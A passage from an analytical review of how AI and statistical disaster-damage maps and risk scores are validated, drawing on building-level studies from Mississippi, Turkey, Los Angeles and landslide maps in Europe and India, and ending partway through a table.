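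For some purposes, image readers are the right standard. Copernicus analysts still make most of their damage maps by eye, and relief agencies already act on them. If Copernicus wants to know whether software could produce the same maps faster, it should compare the software with its analysts. There is also fairly strong evidence that models can find collapsed buildings in images, since drone and satellite labels gave similar totals for "destroyed" and Xiao and colleagues' model found 90% of total collapses. An agency deciding where to send search teams in the first hours could reasonably rely on such a model if it has been tested on a disaster it wasn't trained on.

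Researchers can also use labels to choose between models, although small differences in score mean little. Guo and colleagues report that recent methods differ by about one point on xBD. Manzini and colleagues question the value of even a 10% gain, because it is smaller than the 29% disagreement between drone and satellite labels. Whether such a gain is meaningful depends on the kind of errors in the labels. Random errors lower every model's score by a similar amount, so the better model will usually still score higher. Errors that are mostly in one direction are more harmful, because if satellite labels systematically understate damage, a model that also understates it will score higher than one that finds the damage the labellers missed.

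Image labels are a poor basis for telling families they can go home, because the buildings that matter most for that decision are unsound ones that look sound from above. Developers could estimate how many such buildings their labels miss, at least for one disaster, if inspectors visited a random sample of those labelled "no damage".

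## Building-by-building comparisons with ground inspection after disasters

Few researchers have compared a damage map with ground records building by building. Manzini and colleagues looked for such tests of automated assessments in 2025 and found only two, covering 830 buildings in Mississippi and 172 in Beirut. Studies of the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey have added a few more. All of these researchers first had to match each ground record to a building on the map, and mismatches can make a tool seem more or less accurate than it is.

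### Rolling Fork, Mississippi

In March 2023, a tornado devastated the small town of Rolling Fork, and a satellite photographed the town the next day. Microsoft's AI for Good lab labelled 153 examples in that image, trained a model on them and, two days after the tornado, gave the American Red Cross damage estimates for 1,347 buildings. Over the following weeks, Red Cross teams assessed the damage at 909 addresses. *Rapid building damage assessment workflow* (Robinson, Nsutezo and colleagues, 2023) tests the model's estimates against those assessments.

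They converted each address to a point and matched it to the nearest building outline within 20 metres, which gave matches for 830 of the 909 addresses. A building counted as flagged if the model classed any part of it as damaged, and as truly damaged if the Red Cross put it in one of the two highest of FEMA's five classes, "major damage" or "destroyed". By these definitions, the map had a precision of 86% and a sensitivity of 80%.

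The 80% sensitivity mostly reflects buildings that the tornado destroyed. When the researchers counted only those as damaged, sensitivity rose to 90% and precision fell to 84%. If both calculations used the same threshold, as they appear to have done, then of every 100 buildings the model flagged, 84 were destroyed and only about 2 had major damage. The two sensitivities imply that the town had about 14 buildings with major damage for every 100 flagged, so the model found roughly one in seven of them (between 12% and 19%, allowing for rounding in the published figures). For decisions about re-entry, this share is more relevant than the 80%, because people may try to go on living in a house with major damage but not in a destroyed one.

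The lab had also checked the map against 250 buildings that it labelled from the satellite image, and found a precision of 96% and a sensitivity of 74%. Precision may be lower against the Red Cross records because some houses with visible roof damage had only "minor" damage on FEMA's scale, which counts as undamaged here. Some records may also have been matched to the wrong house. Sensitivity was higher against the Red Cross records, but with only 250 buildings in the lab's check, that difference could easily be chance.

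The sample is a bigger concern. The Red Cross did not assess every building, and Robinson and colleagues don't explain how it chose the addresses. The Red Cross also had the map before its teams set out. If they used it to decide which streets to visit, they were less likely to find damaged buildings that the map had marked as undamaged, and the reported sensitivity is too high. Rolling Fork was also a fairly easy case because the image was clear and the tornado flattened many buildings.

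### Hospitals and dialysis centres in Turkey

Ramachandran, Yadav and Schroeder (2025), in *Implementation of remote-sensing models to identify post-disaster health facility damage*, tested Microsoft's and Google's satellite damage maps of the 2023 earthquakes. They looked up 25 hospitals, 13 dialysis centres and 454 pharmacies in Antakya, Kahramanmaraş and İskenderun. On Microsoft's map, a building counted as damaged if the model had marked more than 40% of its outline. If a facility's location fell just outside an outline, they matched it to any damaged building whose centre was within 25 metres. Google's map has a point for each building instead of an outline, and its developers had set a separate cut-off score for each city.

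The two maps often disagreed. Microsoft's showed damage at 10.4% of the facilities and Google's at 4.3%. Cohen's kappa was 0.32 overall and only 0.05 in İskenderun, where agreement was barely better than chance.

The researchers found no damage records for the pharmacies, so their accuracy figures cover only the other 38 facilities, of which seven were damaged. Each map identified three of the seven, a sensitivity of 42.9%. The 95% confidence interval is 9.9% to 81.6%, so the maps could be nearly useless or fairly good at detecting damage. Microsoft's map wrongly flagged 2 of the 31 undamaged facilities and Google's flagged 1, which gives specificities of 93.6% and 96.8%.

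Most of this comparison relied on satellite images, not ground inspection. For the hospitals, two members of the study team looked at the images and agreed on a damage class. Only the dialysis centres had ground data, from the Turkish Nephrological Institute. The counts in this table follow from the published percentages.

| | Damaged | Found by Microsoft's map | Found by Google's map | Reference standard |
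|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hospitals** | 3 of 25 | 3 | 2 | Satellite images |
| **Dialysis centres** | 4 of 13 | 0 | 1 | Ground data |

In their report on HASTE, Robinson and colleagues describe the 43% as a result against ground truth, but the Microsoft map's three correct flags were all at hospitals, where the comparison did not use ground data. At the facilities with ground data, the map missed all four that were damaged. Four is a very small sample, though, and a map that finds 60% of damaged buildings would still miss all four about once in 40 tries.

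Ramachandran and colleagues suggest that hospitals were easier for the models because they are larger and stand further from other buildings. That is plausible, but the models may also have scored better there because the people who graded the hospitals used the same kind of image and would have missed much of the same damage.

The researchers also left out facilities that they couldn't identify at the mapped location. This was a reasonable way to remove wrong addresses, but it may also have removed a few buildings that the earthquake had flattened.

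### When results end up on the wrong building

Ramachandran and colleagues examined satellite images of 50 of the facilities to find out what had gone wrong. In 13 cases, Microsoft's map had merged several small buildings into one outline. If three buildings of equal size share an outline and one collapses completely, the damaged fraction is 33%, below the 40% cut-off, so the map shows all three as undamaged.

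Google's map had the opposite problem with large buildings. In eight cases it had several points on a single building, so damage to one wing could make a whole hospital count as damaged. The maps divided up the cities so differently that areas with an average of 36 buildings on Microsoft's map had 98 on Google's. The facilities' own coordinates were a smaller problem, causing errors in four cases. In three of these, the point was just outside the building.

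At 11 of the 50 facilities, at least one map was wrong about the damage itself. Six of those buildings looked completely destroyed, yet one or both maps showed them as undamaged. This is surprising because overhead images normally show collapse better than other kinds of damage. One possible cause is that a building can fall sideways and leave much of its rubble outside its outline, where Microsoft's method in Turkey did not count it. Another is that the reviewers used images from Bing and Google Maps, which may show buildings that came down after the models' images were taken.

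HASTE now adds margins around each building outline, which should capture more of the rubble. But in a dense street, a 20-metre margin mostly covers other buildings. For a house 10 metres square, the outline and margin together cover more than 20 times the area of the house.

Building outlines may not line up with the satellite image. In İslahiye, Guo and colleagues found that the image was up to 5 metres out of position, and they shifted it before testing their models. Without that correction, half the outline of a 10-metre-wide house could have been over the street or the house next door.

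Researchers who match separate records to buildings on a map also have to choose a maximum distance. A short limit leaves many records unmatched, while a long one matches more of them to the wrong building. In *Territorial deprivation and remotely mapped building damage after the 2026 Colombia earthquake*, Mestre Carrillo, Castro-Rebolledo and Lozano (2026) linked Copernicus damage points to building outlines within 10 metres. They allowed only one point per building and could place 430 of 543. They excluded the buildings around each of the other 113 points, because one of those buildings was probably damaged and they couldn't tell which. At Rolling Fork, the limit was 20 metres and one building could receive several records.

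Wrong matches distort results more where damage is scattered. Suppose a perfect tool assesses a town where 10% of the buildings are damaged, and researchers attach one record in ten to a neighbouring building. If damage is scattered at random, the tool's sensitivity will appear to be 91%, because most of the misplaced damage records are attached to intact buildings. If 80% of the neighbours of damaged buildings are also damaged, it will appear to be 98%. Matching errors were therefore probably less serious at Rolling Fork, where the tornado flattened whole streets, than they would be in a city where single apartment blocks collapsed.

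### Averaging over a neighbourhood

Ramachandran and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't require an exact match. They divided the cities into hexagons about 380 metres across and calculated the share of damaged buildings in each. They then treated every facility in the worst-hit quarter of the hexagons as probably damaged.

| | Damaged facilities found (of 7) | False alarms (of 31) |
|---|---|---|
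| **Microsoft, single buildings** | 3 | 2 |
| **Microsoft, area average** | 5 | 4 |
| **Google, single buildings** | 3 | 1 |
| **Google, area average** | 4 | 5 |

Microsoft's map correctly flagged two more facilities but raised two more false alarms, which is worthwhile if missing a hospital is worse than making an unnecessary visit. Google's map correctly flagged one more and raised four more false alarms. With so few facilities, either change could be due to chance. The Microsoft map's new sensitivity is 71%, with a confidence interval of 29% to 96%.

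The area average can identify a badly hit neighbourhood, but it gives an intact clinic the same result as the collapsed one across the road. Because the method always selects the worst quarter, it would flag roughly a quarter of the hexagons even after an earthquake that had done little damage anywhere. Ramachandran and colleagues propose using it to decide where to put temporary medical facilities, which seems sensible because that decision depends on the state of the whole district. It would be of little use to an official deciding whether patients can return to one hospital.

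### Comparisons with the Turkish government's inspections

*The EEFIT Remote Sensing Reconnaissance Mission for the February 2023 Turkey Earthquakes* (Voelker, Milillo and colleagues, 2024) compared several damage maps with the damage classes that the Turkish environment ministry published for about 1.3 million buildings after the earthquakes. This study has far more ground records than any other here. It was part of a British-led mission of earthquake engineers, who also surveyed 330 structures in March 2023.

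Microsoft's map agreed much better with other people's reading of satellite images than with the inspectors. Its correlation was 0.62 with the Copernicus maps but only 0.29 with the ministry's classes. (A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of values rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 that they show no such relationship.)

The researchers found a similar gap for Macchiarulo and colleagues' radar model. It missed 3.7% of the buildings that Copernicus had marked as destroyed, but 23% of those that the ministry had recorded as collapsed. A developer with only the Copernicus labels could not have known about the higher figure.

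Copernicus's human analysts missed even more, giving no "destroyed" label to 50.3% of the buildings that the ministry recorded as collapsed. The two sources still agreed on 96.1% of all the buildings compared because collapses were rare, at most about 8% of the total.

Some of these misses probably weren't errors by the analysts. Voelker and colleagues counted only the highest Copernicus class as collapse, so a fallen building that an analyst had marked "damaged" would count as a miss. The satellite images were from 7 to 9 February and the ministry data from 20 February, so some buildings may have collapsed in between. The researchers warn that the ministry data may have been preliminary, because officials later changed some classes, presumably after residents objected. They also paired most records by distance, with a limit of 10 metres, which would have produced some wrong matches. Even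 so, there would have to be many such cases to explain why the analysts missed half of all collapses.

The engineers used a slower but more reliable method to identify the buildings in their own survey, comparing the roof, windows and surroundings in photographs from the visit with Google Street View and satellite images. They identified 206 of the 330 buildings. Heavily damaged buildings are harder to recognise, so the 206 may include too few of them. Across the 206, the engineers' grades and the ministry's were closer to each other than those from any other pair of sources.

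In a separate comparison of which buildings had collapsed, the two ground surveys agreed on only 76.5%. They took place weeks apart and defined collapse differently, which may explain some of the disagreement. But a tool that matched the ministry's assessments for three in four buildings might be doing about as well as a second team of engineers.

No study from 2026 seems to have compared a damage map with official inspection records building by building. Mestre Carrillo and colleagues had no ground data for the August earthquake in Colombia. They were careful to label buildings without a damage point "no visible damage (proxy)" rather than undamaged.

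### Haiti and Beirut

People missed damage in aerial images before AI models were used to assess it. After the 2010 earthquake in Haiti, hundreds of volunteers graded buildings from aerial photographs. They marked only the two most severe grades on the European damage scale because they could not reliably see lighter damage from above. Engineers who compared the results with ground surveys found that the volunteers had underestimated the damage. The volunteers worked without a model, so the error came from the limits of the images.

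Manzini and colleagues describe a comparison made after the 2020 port explosion in Beirut. Researchers compared a radar damage map from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory and the California Institute of Technology with in-person inspections of 172 buildings, which had graded damage in six classes from none to full collapse. The map's values correlated with the inspectors' classes, but a correlation doesn't show how many damaged buildings the map would have missed at a given threshold. Each pixel was about 10 metres across, large enough to cover parts of several buildings, and Manzini and colleagues could not establish how the researchers had turned pixels into results for single buildings.

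Explosion damage also only loosely resembles damage from a natural disaster. A blast hits a building from one side and breaks windows and façades first, whereas an earthquake shakes the whole frame from the ground up. A radar map that can rank buildings by blast damage therefore may not be able to rank them by earthquake damage such as cracked columns.

### Damage hidden from above

In Antakya, the British-led engineers graded one building as having "very heavy damage", the second-highest grade on the European scale. Its sides were badly damaged, but the roof looked intact from above, and Microsoft's map gave it a damaged fraction of 0%. Better training on overhead images would not have helped much, because the image showed little of the damage.

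Several other kinds of serious damage are just as hard to see from above.

| Damage | Why an overhead image may not show it | What an inspector would check |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-storey failure | The weak ground floor leans or gives way while the roof stays in one piece | Whether the ground floor is upright and its columns are intact |
| Cracked columns | The roof and floors cover them | Columns inside the building and in any basement or car park |
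| Flooded interior | The water may have drained away and left the roof unmarked | Water lines, soaked walls and damaged floors |
| Shifted foundation | The house may have moved by less than the error in the image's position | The joint between the walls and the foundation |

A soft storey is much weaker or more flexible than the storeys above it, often because shop windows or garage doors take the place of walls. An earthquake's sideways movement concentrates in that storey. If it collapses, the rest of the building can drop by about three metres and land almost in one piece. The roof is then lower but may look nearly the same as before in an image taken from directly overhead.

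Measuring height could reveal some of these collapses. Voelker and colleagues tried this with a model that estimates building heights from a radar image, then calculated how likely a building of each height was to have collapsed. They used only images from after the earthquake, so a building measured at three metres might be the remains of an apartment block or an undamaged bungalow. A height measured before the earthquake would distinguish the two. Even then, the method could not detect a cracked column in a building still standing at its full height.

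A shifted house is also hard to detect because a move of 30 centimetres, which can break the connection between a house and its foundation, is only about one pixel in a good satellite image. In İslahiye, the whole image was out of position by up to 5 metres, and with errors like that, software that treated every small shift as damage would flag most of a town.

Developers can partly compensate by giving a model information that isn't in the picture. Singh, Hoskere and Milillo (2024), in *Multiclass Post-Earthquake Building Assessment Integrating High-Resolution Optical and SAR Satellite Imagery*, trained a model on the Turkish ministry's damage classes. Besides the satellite image of each building, they gave it measures of how hard the ground had shaken there, how stiff the soil was and how much the radar signal had changed. They report that the added data improved the model's accuracy and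 helped it in parts of the earthquake zone where it had not been trained.

A model can use such data to infer that hidden damage is likely, but rarely to identify which buildings have it. Suppose 100 apartment blocks in a strongly shaken district look the same from above, and 30 of them have cracked columns. If the model's other data are also the same for every block, the best it can do is give each one a 30% chance of damage. This estimate can help an agency choose which district to inspect first, but it would not justify clearing any of the 100 blocks. Inspectors would still have to visit them all to find the 30 with cracked columns.

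### Photographs taken from the street

A photograph from the street can show walls, windows and the ground floor, so it should help reveal some of this hidden damage. In *Automated Wildfire Damage Assessment from Multi-view Ground-level Imagery*, Esparza, Gupta and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 buildings from each of the Eaton and Palisades fires, which burned in Los Angeles County in January 2025. They used GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model from 2024, to classify each building as undamaged, affected or destroyed, and compared the results with the state's damage inspection records. In one approach the model gave a class directly, and in the other it first completed a checklist of signs such as broken windows and burn marks.

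Given one photograph of the front of each building, GPT-4o recognised at least 97% of the destroyed buildings but only 13% to 36% of the affected ones, depending on the fire and the approach. It classified most of the affected buildings it missed as undamaged. When the researchers added other available photographs of the same buildings, it recognised 77% to 95% of the affected ones.

The explanation is reasonable, since a burnt back wall won't appear in a picture of the front, but a serious flaw in the test makes the evidence for using several views weaker than it looks. Almost all the affected buildings had more than one photograph, while few of the others did. In the Eaton sample, 175 of the 190 affected buildings had more than one, compared with 3 of the 155 undamaged buildings and 6 of the 155 destroyed ones. In the Palisades sample, all 190 affected buildings did, compared with 11 undamaged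 and 8 destroyed ones.

Labelling every building with more than one photograph "affected", without looking at the pictures, would have worked about as well as GPT-4o. This rule would have found 92% of the affected buildings in the Eaton sample, with a precision of 95%, and all of them in the Palisades sample, with a precision of 91%. GPT-4o may not have used the number of photographs as a clue. Still, the researchers could not measure how many false alarms the extra views would cause, because they had almost no undamaged buildings with extra photographs.

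The inspectors probably took the extra photographs because they had already seen damage. If so, the test partly measured how well the model could describe damage that an inspector had already found and photographed. A fairer test would use the same views of every building, such as one photograph of each side, taken before anyone decided on a class.

The sample also had an unusual mix of buildings. Esparza and colleagues merged three of the state's damage classes to form "affected", but only 9 of the 190 affected buildings in the Eaton sample came from the two more serious classes, "minor" and "major". The test therefore provides little evidence about badly damaged houses that are still standing. Affected buildings were far more common in the sample (38%) than in the full Eaton records (about 6%). If the single-photograph results for the direct approach held across all the Eaton buildings,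 about 9% of those that GPT-4o called undamaged would have some damage, compared with 46% in the sample.

OpenAI has since replaced GPT-4o with much stronger models, which might detect more in a single photograph but still couldn't assess a wall that the photograph doesn't show. Esparza and colleagues cite an earlier model by Luo and Lian that had the same weakness, although its developers had trained it on about 18,000 photographs from California wildfires. Its F1 score was 0.99 for destroyed houses and 0.95 for undamaged ones, but 0.73 for affected ones.

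*Post-hurricane building damage assessment using street-view imagery and structured data* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2026) combined street-level photographs with each building's age and value and the local wind speed. The model was 92.67% accurate on homes that field researchers had surveyed after Hurricane Ian struck Florida in 2022. Adding the building and wind data gave better results than using the photographs alone. However, the survey teams had sampled buildings selectively, and people had checked and curated the records afterwards, so accuracy could be quite different if the model assessed every house in a street. Overall accuracy is also a weak measure of how well the model identifies the rarer damage classes.

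Cameras on vehicles avoid one problem with the California test, because they record every building along the route whether or not anyone has noticed damage. *Building Damage Assessment Using AI and Video from Vehicle-Mounted Camera* (Osasa, Kato and colleagues, 2025) compared the results of a model trained on pictures from earlier Japanese earthquakes with a visual assessment in the city of Suzu. The model's results were adequate for total destruction but tended to underestimate partial destruction. A camera on a passing car records mainly the side of a building that faces the road, so it would miss a cracked column at the back or inside.

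## Risk scores issued before an event, tested by site checks and later damage

A risk score is harder to check than a damage map, which an inspector can check the next morning, because the event may be decades away and one outcome is weak evidence about a small probability. If one model gives a house a 1% chance of burning this year and another gives it 3%, a year without a fire favours the first model by only 1.02 to 1 (0.99 / 0.97). Ten such years raise the ratio to about 1.23 to 1. A fire would favour the second model by 3 to 1, but a fire is possible under both models.

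Large groups of assets provide better evidence, but less than their size suggests, because a single wildfire, earthquake or storm can damage many of them at once. Among 1,000 houses, the first model predicts that 10 will burn in a year and the second predicts 30. If houses burned independently, one year's count would usually show which model was more accurate. But one wildfire can burn 300 houses in an afternoon, and in most years none of the 1,000 will burn. The number of separate events therefore matters more than the number of buildings. If researchers have tested a score on 7,000 buildings in one earthquake, they have tested only once how well it predicts damage in an unfamiliar earthquake.

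### Checking the inputs, the outcomes and the physics

An agency can check a score's inputs without waiting for a disaster. Inspectors visit a random sample of assets and record the number of storeys, the roof covering, the vegetation near the walls or the state of the drains. They compare these with the data the software used, recalculate the scores with the corrected values and count how many assets change class.

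*Earthquake risk assessment using artificial intelligence* studied buildings hit by the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey. Its models were nearly 90% accurate when they had each building's age and about 80% accurate without it. Including age also made them much better at identifying severely damaged buildings. A wrong age could be worse than a missing one, because the model would use it as if it were correct. Even with correct inputs, a model may weight them wrongly and produce a wrong score.

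An outcome test compares the risk ranking with later damage. Researchers need records for undamaged and low-rated assets as well as damaged ones. For example, if 60% of the damaged buildings had the top rating, the ranking performed much better than chance if only 10% of all buildings had that rating, but no better than chance if 60% did.

Engineers can also review whether a result makes physical sense. More steel in a column should not raise a building's risk, and flat ground should not be the likeliest place for a landslide. Such a review can also find a weakness that a score based only on movement between floors would miss. A University of East London study, described by the Argentine news site Infobae, simulated a five-storey concrete building in two recorded earthquakes, Northridge (1994) and Kobe (1995). The largest sideways movement of one floor relative to the next was 0.45% of the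 storey height for Northridge and 0.34% for Kobe, both well below the 1% limit the researchers used. A separate check found that one column had a ductility factor of 2.3, below the recommended minimum of 3, so it might break before it had bent far enough.

A reviewer might also question why the Northridge record, which put 3.4 times as much demand on the structure as the Kobe record, produced only 1.32 times as much movement between floors. A lightly damaged building usually sways roughly in proportion to the demand at its own natural frequency, so an engineer would want to know which frequency the 3.4 refers to. There may be a good explanation, but someone who checked only whether the building passed would have no reason to look for it.

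A review by engineers depends on their expectations, which can be wrong. At Ballina, 82% of predictions overestimated the load at which a simple foundation would fail. Engineers have good reason to investigate a result they find implausible, but their approval of a plausible result is much weaker evidence that it is correct.

### Forecasts, hindcasts and separate test data

A true forecast is a score fixed and dated before the event. In a hindcast, researchers build or adjust the model after an event and test it on records from that event held out of training. Nearly all published accuracy figures for machine-learned earthquake scores come from hindcasts. Hindcasts are useful, but the developers know which disaster they are predicting. They can try several models, inputs and thresholds and publish the combination that works best. They can also use information that nobody had beforehand, such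 as how hard the ground shook in each street.

The choice of test buildings also matters. *From Localized Collapse to City-Wide Impact* (2026) describes models trained on Turkish field records. The researchers removed statistical outliers, then set aside a random 10% of the remaining buildings for the final test, keeping the same mix of damage classes as in the rest. Without the outliers, the test probably contained fewer unusual buildings than a real city would.

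A random split puts neighbouring buildings in both the training and test data. If a contractor built 20 identical apartment blocks on one estate and 12 collapsed, about 18 of the blocks will be in the training data and two in the test data. The model can score well on those two by associating collapse with buildings of that height and age on that soil, even though the pattern may reflect only one contractor's careless work. Leaving out the coordinates does not fully solve this, because soil stiffness and estimated shaking vary gradually across a map and can identify a neighbourhood almost as well as an address.

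Spatial cross-validation makes the test harder. Researchers divide the map into blocks or districts, train the model on all but one, test it on the one left out, and repeat for each one. For an earthquake score, the equivalent test across time leaves out a whole earthquake.

A random split is still the right test for some uses. If inspectors have visited 90% of a town and the mayor wants a provisional estimate for the rest, the model will be assessing buildings whose neighbours are in its training data. It would be wrong to quote the same test result for a town where nobody has inspected any buildings.

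### Building records from the 2023 earthquakes in Turkey

Pürsünlü, Çevik and colleagues published a "safety-first" machine-learning model in *Scientific Reports* in 2026. According to AZoBuild, a construction news site that reported on the unedited version, they used official damage records for 7,292 reinforced concrete buildings in Nurdağı and İslahiye. The model combines three algorithms that build many decision trees. Its inputs are the building's height and construction year, two measures of expected shaking, soil stiffness, and two combinations of these. It classifies a building as unsafe if its score is at least 0.40.

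The model found 88.91% of the unsafe buildings, so it wrongly cleared about 11% of them. Its overall accuracy was 65.73%. AZoBuild also reports that the model could reduce the immediate inspection workload by nearly 38%. If that is the share of buildings the model clears, the three figures imply the following results for every 1,000 buildings.

| | Unsafe | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 317 | 303 | 620 |
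| **Cleared** | 40 | 340 | 380 |
| **Total** | 357 | 643 | 1,000 |

About one in ten cleared buildings would be unsafe, compared with more than one in three overall. That reduction is enough to decide which buildings inspectors should visit first, but far too small to justify letting people back into the 380 cleared buildings without a visit. The 0.40 threshold is also less cautious than it sounds, because if the scores were calibrated, it would suit a situation where clearing an unsafe building is only 1.5 times as bad as flagging a safe one.

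The model flagged every unsafe building of six or more storeys in the test data, but so would a rule that flagged all buildings of that height. The number of safe tall buildings the model cleared would show whether, and by how much, it did better than that rule.

AZoBuild calls the main test data independent but does not explain how the researchers separated them from the training data. The researchers also ran a proper spatial test, training the model in one district and testing it in the other. The model still found most of the unsafe buildings but raised noticeably more false alarms, which are safer errors than missing unsafe buildings. The test was limited, though, because both districts were in the same province and the same earthquakes had damaged them.

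Pürsünlü and colleagues added random errors to the data to imitate mistakes in surveys and GPS positions, and the results remained stable. But real errors are often not random. For example, when owners add a storey without a permit, the official storey count is always too low, and the extra storey makes the building heavier. Only site visits would show how common such errors are.

Hariri Ardebili and Sattar (2026) report higher accuracy from a much smaller sample in *Interpretable AutoML for Post-Earthquake RC Building Damage*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They used field data on more than 240 concrete buildings damaged in the same earthquakes. Their machine-learned models used 15 inputs to classify damage as light, moderate or severe, with a test accuracy of 0.85. A separate model that only had to identify critical damage scored above 0.95.

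These results don't show that the NIST models are better than the safety-first model, because the classes, buildings and inputs differ and the NIST test was probably small. If the test set was a fifth of the buildings, about 48, 41 correct answers would give an accuracy of 0.85 with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.73 to 0.93. The figure for critical damage is also an overall accuracy, so it doesn't show how many critically damaged buildings the model missed.

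The NIST study's models make more physical sense than most. They use indices of how much column and wall a building has for its size, and Hariri Ardebili and Sattar recommend treating values below 0.07 for columns and 0.08 for walls as a warning of critical damage. An engineer would expect a building with few or slender columns to do badly, and can measure the columns on site. But the models also use the strength of the ground shaking, which the study found mattered most for severe damage and which nobody knows before an earthquake. An engineer using such a model in advance would have to assume a level of shaking, and the 0.85 does not include the error in that assumption. The safety-first model avoids this problem by taking its shaking values from Turkey's national hazard maps, which are available before an earthquake.

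Results were weaker in a larger study, *Explainable Ensemble Learning for Rapid Seismic Damage Assessment* (Bıçakcı, Karataş and colleagues, 2026), which tested eight machine-learned models on 16,611 field records from the district of Kırıkhan. The best balanced accuracy, the average sensitivity across the three damage classes, was 0.650, compared with 0.33 for guessing. The model that best identified heavily damaged and collapsed buildings still put 27% of them in a milder class. One of the most useful inputs was the distance to faults and surface ruptures, the places where the ground breaks open. Although faults are often mapped before an earthquake, fresh ruptures can be mapped only afterwards. Bıçakcı and colleagues recommend their models only for preliminary screening before an official assessment.

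#### Testing in another country

All of these models were trained on one earthquake sequence. Other researchers ran a more demanding test with damage surveys from Nepal, Haiti, Serbia and Italy. They trained a model to sort buildings into green, yellow and red using only the number of storeys, the age and the intensity of shaking. When trained and tested on Nepal, it was right for 67% of buildings. When trained on Nepal and tested on Italy, or the other way round, it was right for only 16% to 23%, which is worse than choosing a colour at random.

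Part of the reason is that 61% of the Nepalese buildings were red, while 70% of the Italian ones were green. A ten-year-old, two-storey house is also likely to be built differently in the two countries. Transfer between Italy and Serbia went better, with accuracies of 69% and 56%, but calling every building green would have scored 70% in Italy and 84% in Serbia. The researchers had balanced the classes in training to keep the model from doing this, so accuracy is a rather harsh measure of it. Still, the results do not justify using a model from one country to clear buildings in another.

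Turkey has enough data for better tests. *A big data enabled decision support model for post earthquake damage classification* describes inspection records for 2,432,871 buildings, 965,270 of them reinforced concrete, after earthquakes that affected 17 provinces. Researchers could leave out one province at a time, train a model on the others, and test it on the one left out. They could also score buildings in a city where seismologists expect a major earthquake, such as Istanbul, and give a dated copy of the scores to someone outside the project. A true test would then be to compare those scores with the damage from the next damaging earthquake there, whenever it comes.

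### Landslide maps that score well and look wrong

A landslide susceptibility map ranks slopes by how likely they are to fail. Most are statistical or machine-learned models that relate past landslides to slope angle, rock type, land cover and similar predictors. They usually score well. Fleuchaus, Blum and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective evaluation of landslide susceptibility maps and review of validation practice*, looked at 50 published studies and found that 73% reported an area under the curve of at least 80%, and none reported less than 70%. (The measure is usually the ROC-AUC, in which guessing gives 50%.)

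Steger, Brenning and colleagues (2015), in *Why a high statistical performance cannot be equated with a high plausibility*, tested whether such scores identify good maps. They built 16 models for a landslide-prone area of 1,354 square kilometres in Lower Austria, one for each combination of four methods, two landslide inventories (lists of known landslides) and two sets of predictors. All 16 did about equally well on randomly selected test data, but spatial cross-validation showed considerable differences between models based on different inventories.

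The full paper, *Exploring discrepancies between quantitative validation results and the geomorphic plausibility* (2016), reports that the highest-scoring maps contained relationships that a geomorphologist, a specialist in how landforms develop, would consider implausible. The cause was bias in the landslide inventories. People who map landslides from aerial photographs miss many under trees, and public reports over-represent landslides near roads and houses. If a predictor is related to where people recorded landslides, a model can learn that pattern and score higher for it, because the test landslides come from the same inventory.

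In a hypothetical district, half the land is forest and half is farmland, and 100 landslides occur in each. Surveyors working from photographs record 80 of the landslides on farmland but only 20 in the forest. A map that rates farmland as dangerous and forest as safe would give false reassurance to anyone building a house in the forest. It predicts the real landslides no better than chance, so its true ROC-AUC is 0.5, but it scores 0.65 against the recorded landslides. A model that also used slope angle would start from a higher score, which the same recording error could inflate.

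*Occupancy Modelling of Biased Landslide Inventories* (2026) cites work in Bavaria in which gaps in the landslide inventory led to underestimates of the hazard in poorly mapped areas. The bias varies between inventories. In another study, only 3 of 12 had an excess of landslides near roads, so a standard correction for roads could introduce an error into inventories without that excess.

Correcting for bias can also lower a map's test score. In South Tyrol, researchers fitted their model with variables that described the recording bias, then removed the effect of those variables from its predictions. The adjusted model had a median ROC-AUC of 0.59 to 0.61. They attributed this low score partly to test data with the same bias, which would penalise a model for predicting landslides that nobody had recorded. Fieldwork in the under-recorded areas could show whether the map is poor or better than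 its score suggests, which more testing on the old inventory could not do.

#### Later landslides as a test

Landslides happen often enough in some regions to test old maps. Fleuchaus and colleagues tested maps near Mössingen in south-western Germany, where heavy rain set off landslides in June 2013. One landslide hit a residential area of 30 houses, and three had to be demolished. Four susceptibility maps from before 2013 covered parts of the area, so they could be tested as forecasts.

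| Map | Method | 2013 landslides on the map | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole mountain range | Statistical | 2 | Both on slopes rated highly susceptible |
| Middle of the range | Statistical | 5 | 3 in the highest classes, 2 in a medium class |
| Local area | Statistical | 3 | 1 predicted well, 2 on slopes rated stable |
| Single site | Physical calculation of slope stability | 2 | 1 predicted well, 1 only in its upper part |

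The local map rated the slope of the largest landslide as stable and some nearly flat ground as highly dangerous. Nobody had validated the map, and a geologist could have spotted the error on the flat ground before any landslide happened. The map of the whole range correctly rated the slopes of both its landslides as dangerous, but this was easy because it gave nearly every moderately steep slope that rating. The physical model missed the foot of one landslide because it mainly represents shallow slides. Five landslides are too few to rank the methods, and Fleuchaus and colleagues present the comparison as a demonstration.

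A larger test in Lower Austria was more encouraging. The provincial government has used a statistical landslide map to guide planning since 2014, and *A framework to update 10-year-old landslide susceptibility predictions* (Lima, Steger and colleagues, 2023) compared it with landslides that happened afterwards. The map's "high" class covers 6% of the province and contained 70% of the landslides used to make the map. In preliminary results, it contained 61% of later landslides from a high-quality inventory, about ten times the share expected by chance. This is strong evidence that the map ranks land usefully.

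The share fell to 36% against a low-quality inventory. The map was the same, so at least part of the difference must come from the landslide records. Dangerous zones are often narrow, so a record 100 metres out of position can easily put a landslide outside one. Even at 61%, nearly two in five later landslides fell outside the "high" class, so a planner should not treat the rest of the province as safe.

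Two later studies had less favourable results for the maps. In the Indian state of Kerala, *Analyzing the posterior predictive capability and usability of landslide susceptibility maps* (2025) compared three existing maps with landslides that happened after the maps were published. The overall pattern was plausible, but the susceptibility classes overlapped in their density of new landslides, so a higher class did not reliably mean more landslides. The maps' ratings for the same place also often differed.

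Qadri and Ceccato (2025), in *Landslide Susceptibility Map Based on Machine Learning*, trained four machine-learning models on older landslides and tested them on landslides from the May 2023 storms in Emilia-Romagna, Italy, which set off more than 65,000. This was a hindcast, since they already knew about the storms, but the test landslides occurred after those in the training data. All four models had a ROC-AUC above 83% in the ordinary test.

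| Model | Older landslides used | New landslides in the "high" and "very high" classes |
|---|---|---|
| All types, national data | 22,400 | 66.3% |
| All types, regional data | 2,456 | 83.45% |
| Rainfall-induced, national data | 6,321 | 76.8% |
| Rainfall-induced, regional data | 281 | 12.8% |

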